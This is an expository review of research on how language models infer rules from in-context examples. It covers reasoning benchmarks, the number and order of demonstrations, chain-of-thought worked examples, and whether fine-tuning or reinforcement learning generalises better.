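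Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat found the category in 75% of games and the open model GPT-OSS-120B in 68%. Both are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The best non-reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.1, found it in 41%. But two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, scored 12% and 21%, below every non-reasoning model.

Models that relied more on positive tests succeeded less often, with a rank correlation of −0.78 across the twelve models. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning. Negative tests are more useful in this benchmark because nearly every game starts with examples from too narrow a category. A model whose hypothesis was too broad would need positive tests to correct it.

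GPT-5.2-Chat proposed a rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter, at some point in 92% of the games it lost. Bertolazzi and colleagues link such rules to failure, but lost games can run for more turns, which gives a model more chances to propose one.

Hero's Journey, a benchmark by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), gives the model its examples and requires it to act on them. The model reads accounts of earlier adventures in which different weapons defeated guardians of different classes and roles. It must then defeat a guardian with a new combination of class and role. The hidden rule determines the weapon in four of the eight tasks, and an extra step or the order of steps in the other four. The model always gets enough information to recover the rule, but it also gets four misleading accounts that follow no pattern.

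A model could also win by trying every weapon. Zheng and colleagues therefore multiply the success rate by an efficiency score,

$$\frac{n/t - 1}{n - 1}$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts that trying everything would take and $t$ is the number the model needed. With five possible weapons, success on the first attempt scores 1, on the third 0.17 and on the fifth 0. The table compares GPT-OSS-120B, which had the highest average of the six models tested, with seven people.

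| Hidden rule | Weapon: model | Weapon: people | Steps: model | Steps: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects of class and role add up | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Class and role each decide one property | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Class decides what role controls | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| One role overrides the class | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

The model beat people on two of the weapon tasks, partly because typing errors and wrong turns made people less efficient. It did much worse than people on rules about steps. It was also worse at stating the rules in words, averaging 0.41 out of 1 against 0.71 for people. All models had a limit of 512 tokens per output, which may have left reasoning models little room to reason.

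Zheng and colleagues also varied how much of the necessary information the accounts contained. On four of the tasks, performance rose until the accounts were sufficient to determine the rule, and doubling the accounts beyond that point improved it little. This is good evidence that the models were using the rule. But on the weapon task where class decides what role controls, scores peaked with incomplete information. They followed the success rate of picking at random among the weapons in the accounts. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.35 on this task without ever stating any part of the rule correctly.

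One prompt made models propose a rule, check it against the examples and revise it. This raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 0.42 to 0.87 on the task where class and role each decide one property, but no such method reliably helped with rules about steps.

### When reasoning makes induction worse

Reasoning usually helped models find the rule in *FALSIFYBENCH*, but Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. They showed eight models transcripts of chess, poker, dice games and blackjack with altered rules, and asked them to state the rules. In chess, for example, a piece might move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules. On one of the altered chess rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while the reasoning models scored below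 25%.

Jin and colleagues explain this with a model of how errors build up. If $e_{k-1}$ is the error in the model's belief before step $k$, the error afterwards is

$$e_k = (1 - \gamma_k \alpha_k)\,e_{k-1} - \gamma_k \varepsilon_k$$

Here $\gamma_k$ is how far the step changes the belief, $\alpha_k$ is how well the step addresses the real question, and $\varepsilon_k$ is random error. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, each step removes 40% of the remaining error. With the same $\gamma$ and $\alpha = -0.2$, each step makes the error 10% larger, so ten steps multiply it by 2.6. They conclude that the expected error first falls and then rises as the reasoning gets longer, but this doesn't follow from the equation alone. If $\gamma$ is constant and $\alpha_k$ and $\varepsilon_k$ vary independently from step to step, the expected squared error can only fall towards a fixed level or rise.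 It could fall and then rise if a chain of reasoning that started in the wrong direction tended to continue in that direction.

The comparison between models also has weaknesses. Two of the four reasoning models had only 32 billion parameters, so differences in size may explain part of the gap, though probably not the poor results of OpenAI's o3. GPT-4o was one of the models tested and also graded the answers. A piece might appear only three times in a transcript, too few to rule out other movement rules, so a model could lose marks for a rule that fitted everything it had seen. A fairer test would run the same model with and without reasoning, on examples that only one rule fits.

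### Grid puzzles and immediate answers

The best-known test of finding a rule from a few examples is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which François Chollet introduced in 2019. A solver sees a few pairs of grids, infers how the first grid in each pair turns into the second, and applies the same transformation to a new grid (Bertolazzi et al.). The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1, and ARC-AGI-2 is its harder successor. OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached a verified score of 92.5% in July 2026.

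These puzzles also test inductive bias. Countless rules fit any few pairs of grids, including absurd ones that treat every new grid differently, but only the rule the designer had in mind is counted as correct. A solver therefore needs preferences close to the designer's. The rise in scores shows that models can now meet this requirement for grids, but not which feature a model would choose when two rules are equally natural, as with the reviews.

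Solving a puzzle and giving an immediate few-shot answer both count as in-context learning, but they are not necessarily the same achievement. A reasoning model can write down a candidate rule, apply it to the example pairs and try another if it fails. When GPT-3 labelled a review, it had to produce the label as its next token, with no chance to check a rule against the demonstrations.

Models can also answer correctly without being able to state the rule. Liu, Wan and Liu found this in models that predicted labels well, and GPT-5.4-mini scored points in Hero's Journey by what looks like copying. A model might also find the right rule when it can check several candidates, but give the wrong answer when it has to respond at once. Testing a model on the same puzzles with its reasoning switched off would show how much of its score depends on checking candidates.

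## How the number, variety and order of examples affect generalisation

Once models could read far longer prompts than GPT-3 could, researchers began testing hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Agarwal and colleagues found substantial gains from hundreds of demonstrations in 2024, and that Bertsch and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising with more examples, particularly on tasks with many possible labels. Researchers have since found limits to these gains in other experiments, and a model that scores higher on queries like the demonstrations doesn't always generalise more broadly.

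### Learning a rule or finding a match

Extra demonstrations can raise accuracy without teaching the model anything about the rule. Suppose a bank sorts messages into 50 equally common kinds, and a model can only copy the label of a demonstration of the same kind as the query. With $N$ random demonstrations, the chance that at least one is of the right kind is

$$1 - \left(\frac{49}{50}\right)^N$$

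A model that classifies a message by copying the label of a matching demonstration needs at least one demonstration of the same kind. If there are 50 equally common kinds of message and the demonstrations are drawn at random, the chance of having one is 28% with 16 demonstrations, 64% with 50 and 98% with 200, so accuracy would keep rising up to hundreds of demonstrations. With only two kinds of message, seven demonstrations would be enough for the chance to pass 99%. Copying could therefore explain why tasks with many labels gain most from long prompts.

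*On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes tasks that a model can do using the few demonstrations most similar to the query from tasks that require learning from the whole set. It found that the classification tasks common in many-shot research mostly test the use of similar examples. According to *AdapShot*, models could handle 64,000 tokens on such tasks, but some already did worse at 16,000 tokens on tasks that required learning from all the examples.

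Demonstrations may also help a model recall test data from its pretraining. *Memorization in In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2024) found that demonstrations usually brought out more memorised text than a prompt without them. Where demonstrations improved performance, the improvement was strongly correlated with this memorisation. This is a reason to test on new material, though the correlation doesn't prove that recall caused the gains.

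Most many-shot studies take the demonstrations and the test items from the same dataset. In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026) took them from separate sources to test translation between Javanese or Sundanese and English or Indonesian. They gave two open models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, between 128 and about a million tokens of examples. Average scores rose by 0.05 to 0.06 on COMET, a measure of translation quality that normally runs from 0 to 1. Most of the gain came within the first 16,000 to 66,000 tokens.

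Salim and colleagues used three kinds of examples: pairs of translated sentences, instructions with responses written entirely in Javanese or Sundanese, and ordinary web text in those languages. The web text helped least. The instructions and responses did about as well as at least one of the two sets of translated pairs, despite containing no translations. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing more of the language, presented as tasks, rather than from learning how sentences correspond across languages. Salim and colleagues caution that, for the same number of tokens, the translated pairs contained only about half as much Javanese or Sundanese.

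### When more examples do harm

In the same translation tests, quality fell once the examples filled half or more of the space available. The Qwen model sometimes did worse than with no examples at all, and its answers became much longer. Cutting the answers short made little difference to the scores.

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, found a similar decline in mathematics. Four models with at most about 8 billion weights improved with the first examples and then got worse as more were added. They also tested two Qwen2.5 models designed for prompts of up to a million tokens, with up to 1,300 examples. Accuracy dropped sharply beyond 900 examples, though less for the 14-billion-weight model than for the 7-billion one. A mismatch between examples and queries is an unlikely cause, because both came from the same dataset. Hu and colleagues suggest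 that so many examples may overload attention or interfere with generalisation, but they did not test either explanation.

Better examples may only delay the decline in accuracy as more are added. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that additional high-quality demonstrations helped at first, but accuracy eventually fell below that of a prompt with none. It attributes the fall to longer prompts, which impair reasoning, and to demonstrations that distract the model from the problem.

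Leading closed models may keep improving with more examples. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) reviews research on models that take images, in which the accuracy of closed models rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, up to hundreds or thousands. Open models levelled off and then declined, and they seemed to imitate the surface form of the examples. The translation and mathematics studies used small open models, so other models may not peak at 900 examples.

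Adding correct examples doesn't reliably cancel out a wrong one. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) corrupted a single demonstration in tasks where the model had to infer a rule. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average, and by as much as 58 on a task that involved identifying an arithmetic operator. The damage persisted as the number of demonstrations grew.

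Belief updating predicts much less damage. If one label in a hundred is wrong and two rules start out equally likely, seven demonstrations that fit only the first rule and one that fits only the second give odds of $99^7/99$, or nearly a trillion to one, in favour of the first. Random labels often did little harm on familiar tasks, but the model could rely on what it already knew about those tasks.

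### The cost of a long prompt

Long prompts can cause errors even when they contain no demonstrations. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents. Median accuracy fell by 10.4 percentage points when the documents grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Three large Llama models lost more than 25 points, while one model lost nothing.

CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) tests whether models can learn new material from a prompt and use it. Experts wrote 500 sets of material, including invented legal systems, product manuals and experimental data, with 1,899 tasks based on them. Most tasks require the model to apply knowledge that the material states outright, so the benchmark covers much more than learning from demonstrations. Without the material, one model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

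Ten models, all using reasoning, solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best, with 23.7%. These models date from late 2025 and have since been replaced by newer ones. The marking was also strict, because an answer had to meet every requirement of its task, and tasks had 16.6 requirements on average. A model that met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about a quarter of the tasks.

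In the tasks closest to learning from examples, the model must find a pattern in data or work within a simulated environment. Average success on these was about 11.8%, roughly six points lower than on the other kinds of task. The data tasks had the longest inputs, averaging 16,700 tokens against 10,400 for the whole benchmark, so it is hard to separate the effect of length from the difficulty of the tasks.

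Dou and colleagues report that success fell as the input grew. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate was more than 20 percentage points lower on inputs above 120,000 tokens than on inputs under 15,000. However, their statistics give a maximum input of 65,000 tokens, so it is unclear what the longest group contains.

A newer model did benefit from a longer context window. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared two versions of Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 long tasks, one with a 200,000-token window and the other with a million-token window. Both could also save notes outside the prompt. The version with the longer window led by 5.8 points after two hours and by 4.4 after twelve. It used the extra space for the history of its own work, which is likely to be more relevant than hundreds of randomly chosen demonstrations.

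### Similar examples and varied examples

Number and variety are easy to confuse. Hundreds more reviews like the original six would still fit both the sentiment rule and the subject rule, but the label on one positive film review would fit only one of them.

One way to choose a small set of demonstrations is to pick those most similar to the query. Salim and colleagues cite earlier research in which this gave much better translations than random selection, especially when the examples came from the same field as the text. But similar examples can leave out part of what the model needs.

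Each prompt in *From Copying to Composition* (2026) assigns new word endings to four features and shows three of the four possible combinations. Suppose the endings are "-ka" for singular, "-mo" for plural, "-ti" for past and "-su" for future. The demonstrations show the singular past ("-kati"), the singular future ("-kasu") and the plural past ("-moti"). The model must give the plural future of a new word, which ends in "-mosu". Copying the ending of any one demonstration gives the wrong answer, but the plural past contains "-mo" and the singular future contains "-su".

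Choosing only the most similar examples could fill the prompt with plural pasts, which repeatedly show "-mo" but never "-su". A varied set would include both. In a task like this, a varied set can also be small. If each of the two features had ten possible values, there would be 100 combinations but only 20 endings, and ten well-chosen demonstrations could show every ending once.

A model shown every part of a task may still fail to combine them, as Liu, Xu and colleagues found with their invented operators. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) also found little benefit from simpler examples. The models it tested had to propose hypotheses that explained a set of observations about categories arranged in a tree. When the question's tree had three or four levels, eight demonstrations with trees of the same height improved performance. Eight with one-level trees didn't improve it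 significantly, although the two kinds of demonstration differed only slightly in their effect.

### Up to a hundred examples of formal tasks

In the experiments so far, models could often draw on knowledge of language or mathematics. De Wynter (2025, revised February 2026) tried to minimise this in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* by using artificial strings, graphs and mazes. He tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks with up to 100 demonstrations. The study covers 1.89 million predictions per model.

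For each task, the table gives the best average accuracy across models and the number of demonstrations that produced it. Some averages leave out models that ran out of tokens. The last column shows the best of three conventional machine learning methods, for the tasks on which de Wynter tested them.

| Task | Best average (%) | Demonstrations | Conventional method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of zeros even? | 80 | 100 | 95 |
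| Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94 | 50 | 87 |
| Is one string the reverse of the other? | 61 | 100 | 72 |
| Do these operations on a stack give this result? | 73 | 50 | 72 |
| Is this vending machine balance right? | 81 | 10 | 84 |
| Do these moves join two parts of a maze path? | 77 | 100 | – |
| Do these moves solve the maze? | 63 | 50 | – |
| Does this path visit every point of a graph once? | 89 | 100 | – |
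| What is the vending machine balance? | 16 | 5 | – |

The highest possible score was about 95%, because de Wynter mislabelled 5% of the items to detect memorisation. The models therefore nearly solved the "abcabb" task. Guessing would give about 50% on every task except the last, so the models learned little about reversed strings or solving mazes. The "abcabb" and maze-solving tasks can both be solved by a simple machine that reads its input once and has no separate memory, yet the models' scores on them differ by 31 points. The comparison with conventional methods is uneven, since those methods had 2,000 training examples.

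On seven of the nine tasks, the models averaged highest with 50 or 100 demonstrations, but part of the improvement came from learning the answer format. With two demonstrations and no instructions, the models averaged 9% on joining parts of a maze path, far below guessing, because answers in the wrong format counted as wrong. With 100 demonstrations, they averaged 77% with the same style of prompt.

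The wording of the instructions mattered less as demonstrations accumulated. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started low but came close to that of normal prompts as the number of demonstrations grew. This makes sense if the instructions are one piece of evidence about the task and each demonstration is another. Differences between the models also shrank. Replacing the wording inside the demonstrations with random words lowered accuracy much more, to an average of 23%, although GPT-4o still reached 63% on counting zeros with 100 demonstrations.

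To test how broadly models generalise, de Wynter kept each rule the same but changed how he generated the test items. He made five test sets, one like the demonstrations and four increasingly different. In the most different sets, strings in the "abcabb" task were more than five times as long as in the original set, and those in the reversal task were more than seven times as long. Accuracy fell as the difference grew, and adding demonstrations did not prevent this. The drop was steepest for prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

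Such changes had a small average effect, although de Wynter calls in-context learning "brittle" under them. He fitted a straight line to the scores and found an average slope of −0.6, or −1.4 for step-by-step prompts. If these slopes are percentage points per test set, the total losses were about 2.4 and 5.6 points. The averages may hide larger losses, because models already near chance on a task have little accuracy to lose. The study left out reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better but still struggle with unfamiliar test items.

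### Order and label balance

The order of the demonstrations affected LLaMA-7B's output in Shen and colleagues' tests, but the effect seems to weaken in longer prompts. *AdapShot* credits Bertsch and colleagues with finding that models became less sensitive to order with more examples. In de Wynter's experiments, shuffling the demonstrations changed average accuracy only slightly.

Salim and colleagues compared taking examples from the start of their dataset with picking them at random, and found no significant difference in translation quality ($p = 0.31$). The examples differed as well as their order, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. Averages can also hide that effect. If one order scored 70% and another 90%, a researcher who used both equally often would report 80%, but someone who writes a single prompt would get either 70% or 90%.

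Label balance matters because the labels in a prompt are evidence of how common each answer is. Suppose 14 of 16 example reviews are positive, and the wording of a new review is three times as likely in a negative review as in a positive one. With balanced labels, a Bayesian learner would assign a 75% probability to the new review being negative. If it instead assumed that positive reviews were seven times as common, as in the prompt, it would assign a 70% probability to the same review being positive. This assumption is correct if future reviews have the same mix, but it will cause errors if they don't.

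Liu found that small open models almost stopped recognising dogs when all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat". In De Wynter's tests, GPT-4o's average accuracy was at least as high when every demonstration had a negative label as with the usual mix, though it varied more. GPT-4o could still have been copying the label, because a model that always gave the negative answer would score about 50% on his balanced yes-or-no tasks. GPT-4o's usual averages, which include the vending machine sums, were only 43% to 58% across the main prompt styles. Scoring positive and negative test items separately would show whether it copied the label.

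## Examples that show their reasoning

A worked example is a demonstration that also shows the steps from the input to the output. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) called these steps a chain of thought and tested whether showing them helped models solve problems they usually got wrong.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" (Wei et al., 2022) compares two ways of demonstrating the same problem, in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary demonstration gives only the answer, 11. The worked example first explains that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model must then work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After the ordinary demonstration, the model answered 27. After the worked example, it wrote that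 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

Writing the steps can help because a model's output becomes part of its input. Once the model has written the 3, it only has to add 6. If $z$ stands for the written steps, the probability of those steps followed by the answer $y$ is

$$p(y, z \mid x, D) = p(z \mid x, D)\; p(y \mid x, z, D)$$

The demonstrations $D$ can therefore affect the steps the model writes, and also the answer it gives after writing them.

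Eight worked examples more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on the GSM8K school maths problems. Models with far fewer than 100 billion weights did not benefit, and scores on the easiest one-step problems improved little or not at all.

A model might learn a method from the examples, copy their format, or just take them as a cue to write some steps before answering. Wei and colleagues found that prompting the model to write a row of dots before its answer didn't help, so a longer output is not enough. Putting the reasoning after the answer, where the model can't use it, didn't help either. Worked examples by three different writers all helped, so the exact wording was not crucial. Also in 2022, Kojima and colleagues got models to reason in steps without any examples by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. A cue can therefore be enough when the model already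 has a suitable method.

### Examples with invalid steps

If models learn a method from worked examples, bad reasoning in the examples should mislead them. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested this with text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems and 125 factual questions that take several steps to answer.

In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one starts with the 10 more chocolates that the sister has, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6, which also gives 39. The table compares several versions of the examples. The F1 score gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one.

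| Steps in the examples | GSM8K (% correct) | Factual questions (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Valid | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Valid, but with their parts shuffled | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Unrelated to the question | 11.0 | 23.9 |

Wang and colleagues report that examples with invalid reasoning steps preserve 80–90% of the performance achieved with valid ones, but that figure includes answers the model would get right without seeing any steps. On GSM8K, valid steps added 33.1 points over examples with no steps, and invalid steps still added 24.1, or 73% of that gain. When the model's final answer was right, its own steps were almost always valid, so it was not copying the faulty logic in the examples. The researchers conclude that the examples mainly draw out reasoning ability the model gained in pretraining.

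The result for unrelated steps is harder to interpret, because those examples also ended with the wrong answer (21 instead of 39). Like random labels, invalid steps of many kinds don't follow a single alternative rule, so a model that ignored them might still learn an unfamiliar method from consistent examples.

### Problems larger than the examples

In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) used examples that did apply a method consistently, and tested whether models could extend it to larger problems. The problems came from Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about rearranging blocks into a given stack. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table, so the solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in order. The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, while the 261 test problems had up to 20. The table gives the percentage solved.

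| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 19.1 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Worked examples of a method for any Blocksworld problem | 37.1 | 37.1 | 51.3 |
| Worked examples of a method for this version only | 40.6 | 24.5 | 59.3 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that worked examples help only when they are very specific to the problem. The table doesn't fully support this, since the general method raised GPT-4's accuracy from 3.8% to 51.3% and helped Claude 3 Opus more than the specific one did. They show more convincingly that accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew, whichever examples the prompt contained, even though the same method works for a stack of any height.

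The same pattern appeared on other tasks. When GPT-4-Turbo had to join the last letters of a list of words, its accuracy with worked examples fell as the lists grew longer, until it was no better than without them. Its answers still contained the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. Across all list lengths, it scored 10.0% with only the question, 52.5% with "Let's think step by step", 51.1% with worked examples and 48.2% with incorrect ones. The worked examples therefore helped no more than the instruction to think step by step. The exception was tracking whether a coin was still heads up after a series of flips, where accuracy stayed at 90% or more until the series reached 31 steps.

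Stechly and colleagues checked whether models failed on long arithmetic expressions because small errors accumulated. GPT-4-Turbo and four other models got all 118 of the necessary single-digit calculations right, so the researchers concluded that the models had failed to learn the procedure. But solving a long expression also requires choosing the right brackets and copying the rest correctly, and small errors in those steps could still accumulate.

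### What stronger models take from worked examples

The models in these experiments are now old. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) returned to the question with open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, with up to 72 billion weights. They tested the models on GSM8K and MATH, a set of 5,000 harder competition problems. They compared prompts with and without examples, and every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

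Cheng and colleagues first found a fault in the scoring. The standard software took the last number in a GSM8K solution as the answer, but without examples the models often put the answer in a box and then kept writing. If a model boxed 18 and then mentioned "2 weeks", the software would record its answer as 2. Worked examples avoided this by showing models where to put the answer. When the researchers changed the software to read the box, models scored higher without examples than with them.

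On the corrected measure, worked examples rarely helped the stronger models, no matter how the researchers chose the examples. Examples with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max worked better than traditional ones, but seldom better than no examples at all. Replacing half of the text in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference. Weaker models such as Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B did benefit from examples, presumably because they could not produce the steps as easily on their own.

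Eight worked examples barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K, but they changed which problems it solved. In Cheng and colleagues' data, the model made 183 errors without examples and 182 with them, and only 91 of the problems it got wrong were the same both times. The examples therefore had some effect, although Cheng and colleagues argue that strong models tend to ignore them.

In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show how quickly models learn a format. They gave Qwen2.5-7B worked examples from GSM8K, which mark the final answer with a special symbol. When software graded the model's answers by looking for this symbol, the model scored 3.0% after one example, 52.8% after four and 81.1% after sixteen. When they instead asked the model to state its final answer separately, it scored 86.9% after one example and 84.5%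 after sixteen. The extra examples taught the model where to put the answer but did not make it better at maths.

They also tested whether the style of the examples matters by replacing the dataset's solutions with correct ones that each model had written itself. The table gives the best GSM8K score, in percent, for each kind of prompt.

| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
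| Problem only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Worked examples from the dataset | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| The model's own solutions as examples | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

Mathstral, a model specialised in maths, lost almost ten points when shown the dataset's solutions but none when shown its own. Examples seem to lower scores when they move a model away from a method that already suits it. Llama gained 13 points from the dataset's examples, but 14 from the cue alone. *TEMPER* (2026) reports a similar result for twelve open models, which averaged 74.9% on GSM8K with worked examples and 80.9% with only a cue.

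### Reasoning models

Reasoning models don't need a cue to write out their steps. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek warned that the usual worked examples might lower its R1 model's scores, and left them out of its evaluations. OpenAI also advised against chain-of-thought prompts for its reasoning models. One possible reason is that people wrote the usual examples for weaker models, so the examples are worse than what a reasoning model would write by itself.

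Wang, Liang and colleagues used long solutions written by R1 as examples in the prompt, choosing those closest to each test problem. They tested three small Qwen3 models and two models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell by 4–8% with three examples. Even the models trained on R1's solutions did worse with them in the prompt.

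The researchers blame two failures: models copy steps from problems that only look similar, and they fail to adapt a useful strategy to the new problem. Their main illustration of copying is unconvincing because the copied step was correct, even if the model had no good reason for it. The model had to arrange the digits 1 to 8 into a number divisible by 22, and it took from an example the idea that two groups of four digits should each add up to 18. The new problem requires this too. The digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the digits in odd and even positions to have sums that differ by a multiple of 11. With these digits, the only possible difference is 0, so each sum must be 18.

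To help find where the harm occurs, the researchers let a model write its reasoning with an example in the prompt, then removed the example before the model answered. In the formula for steps and answers, this removes $D$ from the second factor but keeps it in the first. Accuracy improved but stayed below the level reached with no examples, so part of the harm was already in the reasoning. A longer procedure worked better, in which the model compares the example problem with the new one, extracts a general strategy, and solves the new problem without seeing the example's solution. With extra rounds of revision, this procedure raised one 7-billion-weight model's AIME score by 12 points over answering directly.

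Newer evidence on reasoning models is thin. *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning about worlds with altered rules, reports that examples lowered the accuracy of an updated R1 from 100% to between 88% and 98%. Qwen-2.5-72B, which is not a reasoning model, stayed at 97% or above. (Jin and colleagues had found that reasoning itself can hurt when a model must infer hidden rules.)

Examples still help when they supply something the model lacks. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) uses a task similar to Lepori and colleagues' word grids, in which the layout exists only in the prompt. With 32 demonstrations, GPT-6.1-Terra correctly named the item two steps to the right more than 80% of the time. The demonstrations had no worked steps, and the researchers had switched off the model's reasoning, so the result doesn't show whether the model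 would still need demonstrations if it could reason. The benefit of ordinary demonstrations also depends on the task. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) found an average gain across 12 models of 23.9 points on news classification but only 3.4 on legal text.

Base models, which have been pretrained but not tuned to follow instructions, can also benefit from worked examples. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that longer reasoning in the examples generally raised such models' scores on MATH-500, a selection of maths problems. For harder problems, the developers left the examples out because they could limit how long a model reasoned. These results don't show whether worked examples would help the leading models of 2026 when they can reason at length.

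### Worked solutions as training data

Researchers can also fine-tune a model on worked solutions. In 2025, the s1 and LIMO projects each did this with about a thousand solutions or fewer, and argued that so little data must be drawing out an ability the model already has. Wang, Min and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about prompts. The small number of solutions is not strong evidence by itself, because a long solution can contain thousands of tokens, and a thousand of them could demonstrate a good deal of technique.

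A more direct test is whether the model sometimes solves the same problems before fine-tuning. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that two other base models could solve difficult problems without examples, though sometimes only rarely. Fine-tuning could raise such a model's score by making it succeed more often.

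Reinforcement learning does this without providing solutions. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a version called R1-Zero, for which the model wrote 16 solutions to each training question and software rewarded them, mainly for a correct final answer. Each solution's reward $r_i$ was then compared with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

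Training makes solutions with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, and correct solutions earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, then $A_i$ is 1.73 for each correct solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards are equal and there is nothing to reinforce, so the model must already succeed occasionally for training to work.

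R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, mainly to correct the style. The worked examples that taught Qwen2.5-7B where to put its answer served a similar purpose.

### Does fine-tuning memorise where reinforcement learning generalises?

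In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers, with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards answers that the model produces itself. Both methods started from the same version of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which had already had some fine-tuning, and used the same amount of computation.

In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was to follow directions through a city. Training used compass directions such as "north", and the test used relative ones such as "left". The prompt always stated the current rule. Further tests kept the rules but changed the pictures, using red cards instead of black or new cities instead of New York.

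| Change from training | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, shown in pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Type of direction, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Type of direction, shown in pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The scores are percentages of games won for the cards and percentages of correct steps for the two changes in the type of direction. Fine-tuning made the model worse under every change, and RL made it better. When the score fell from 80.8% to 1.3%, the model had probably kept answering with compass directions. Confusion about the route would not explain so large a fall, since even random choices among the permitted directions should do better.

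The title overstates the contrast, however. After RL, the model still won only about 15% of card games with the new values. RL also relied on a program that checked each answer and let the model try again. Its gain on the new card values was 5.99 points with ten checks, but only 0.48 points with one. RL also depended on prior fine-tuning. It failed completely when Chu and colleagues applied it to the base model, which didn't follow instructions well enough to earn rewards. When they started from a heavily fine-tuned model, RL could not restore its lost ability to follow a new rule.

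Each model also trained on only one rule. "A king counts as 10" and "a king counts as whatever the prompt says" fit that training data equally well, just as sentiment and subject both fit the six reviews. A model fine-tuned on several rules would have had to read the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning must memorise. The data was just as ambiguous under RL, but RL generalised better, perhaps because it reinforces the model's own answers instead of making it imitate someone else's.

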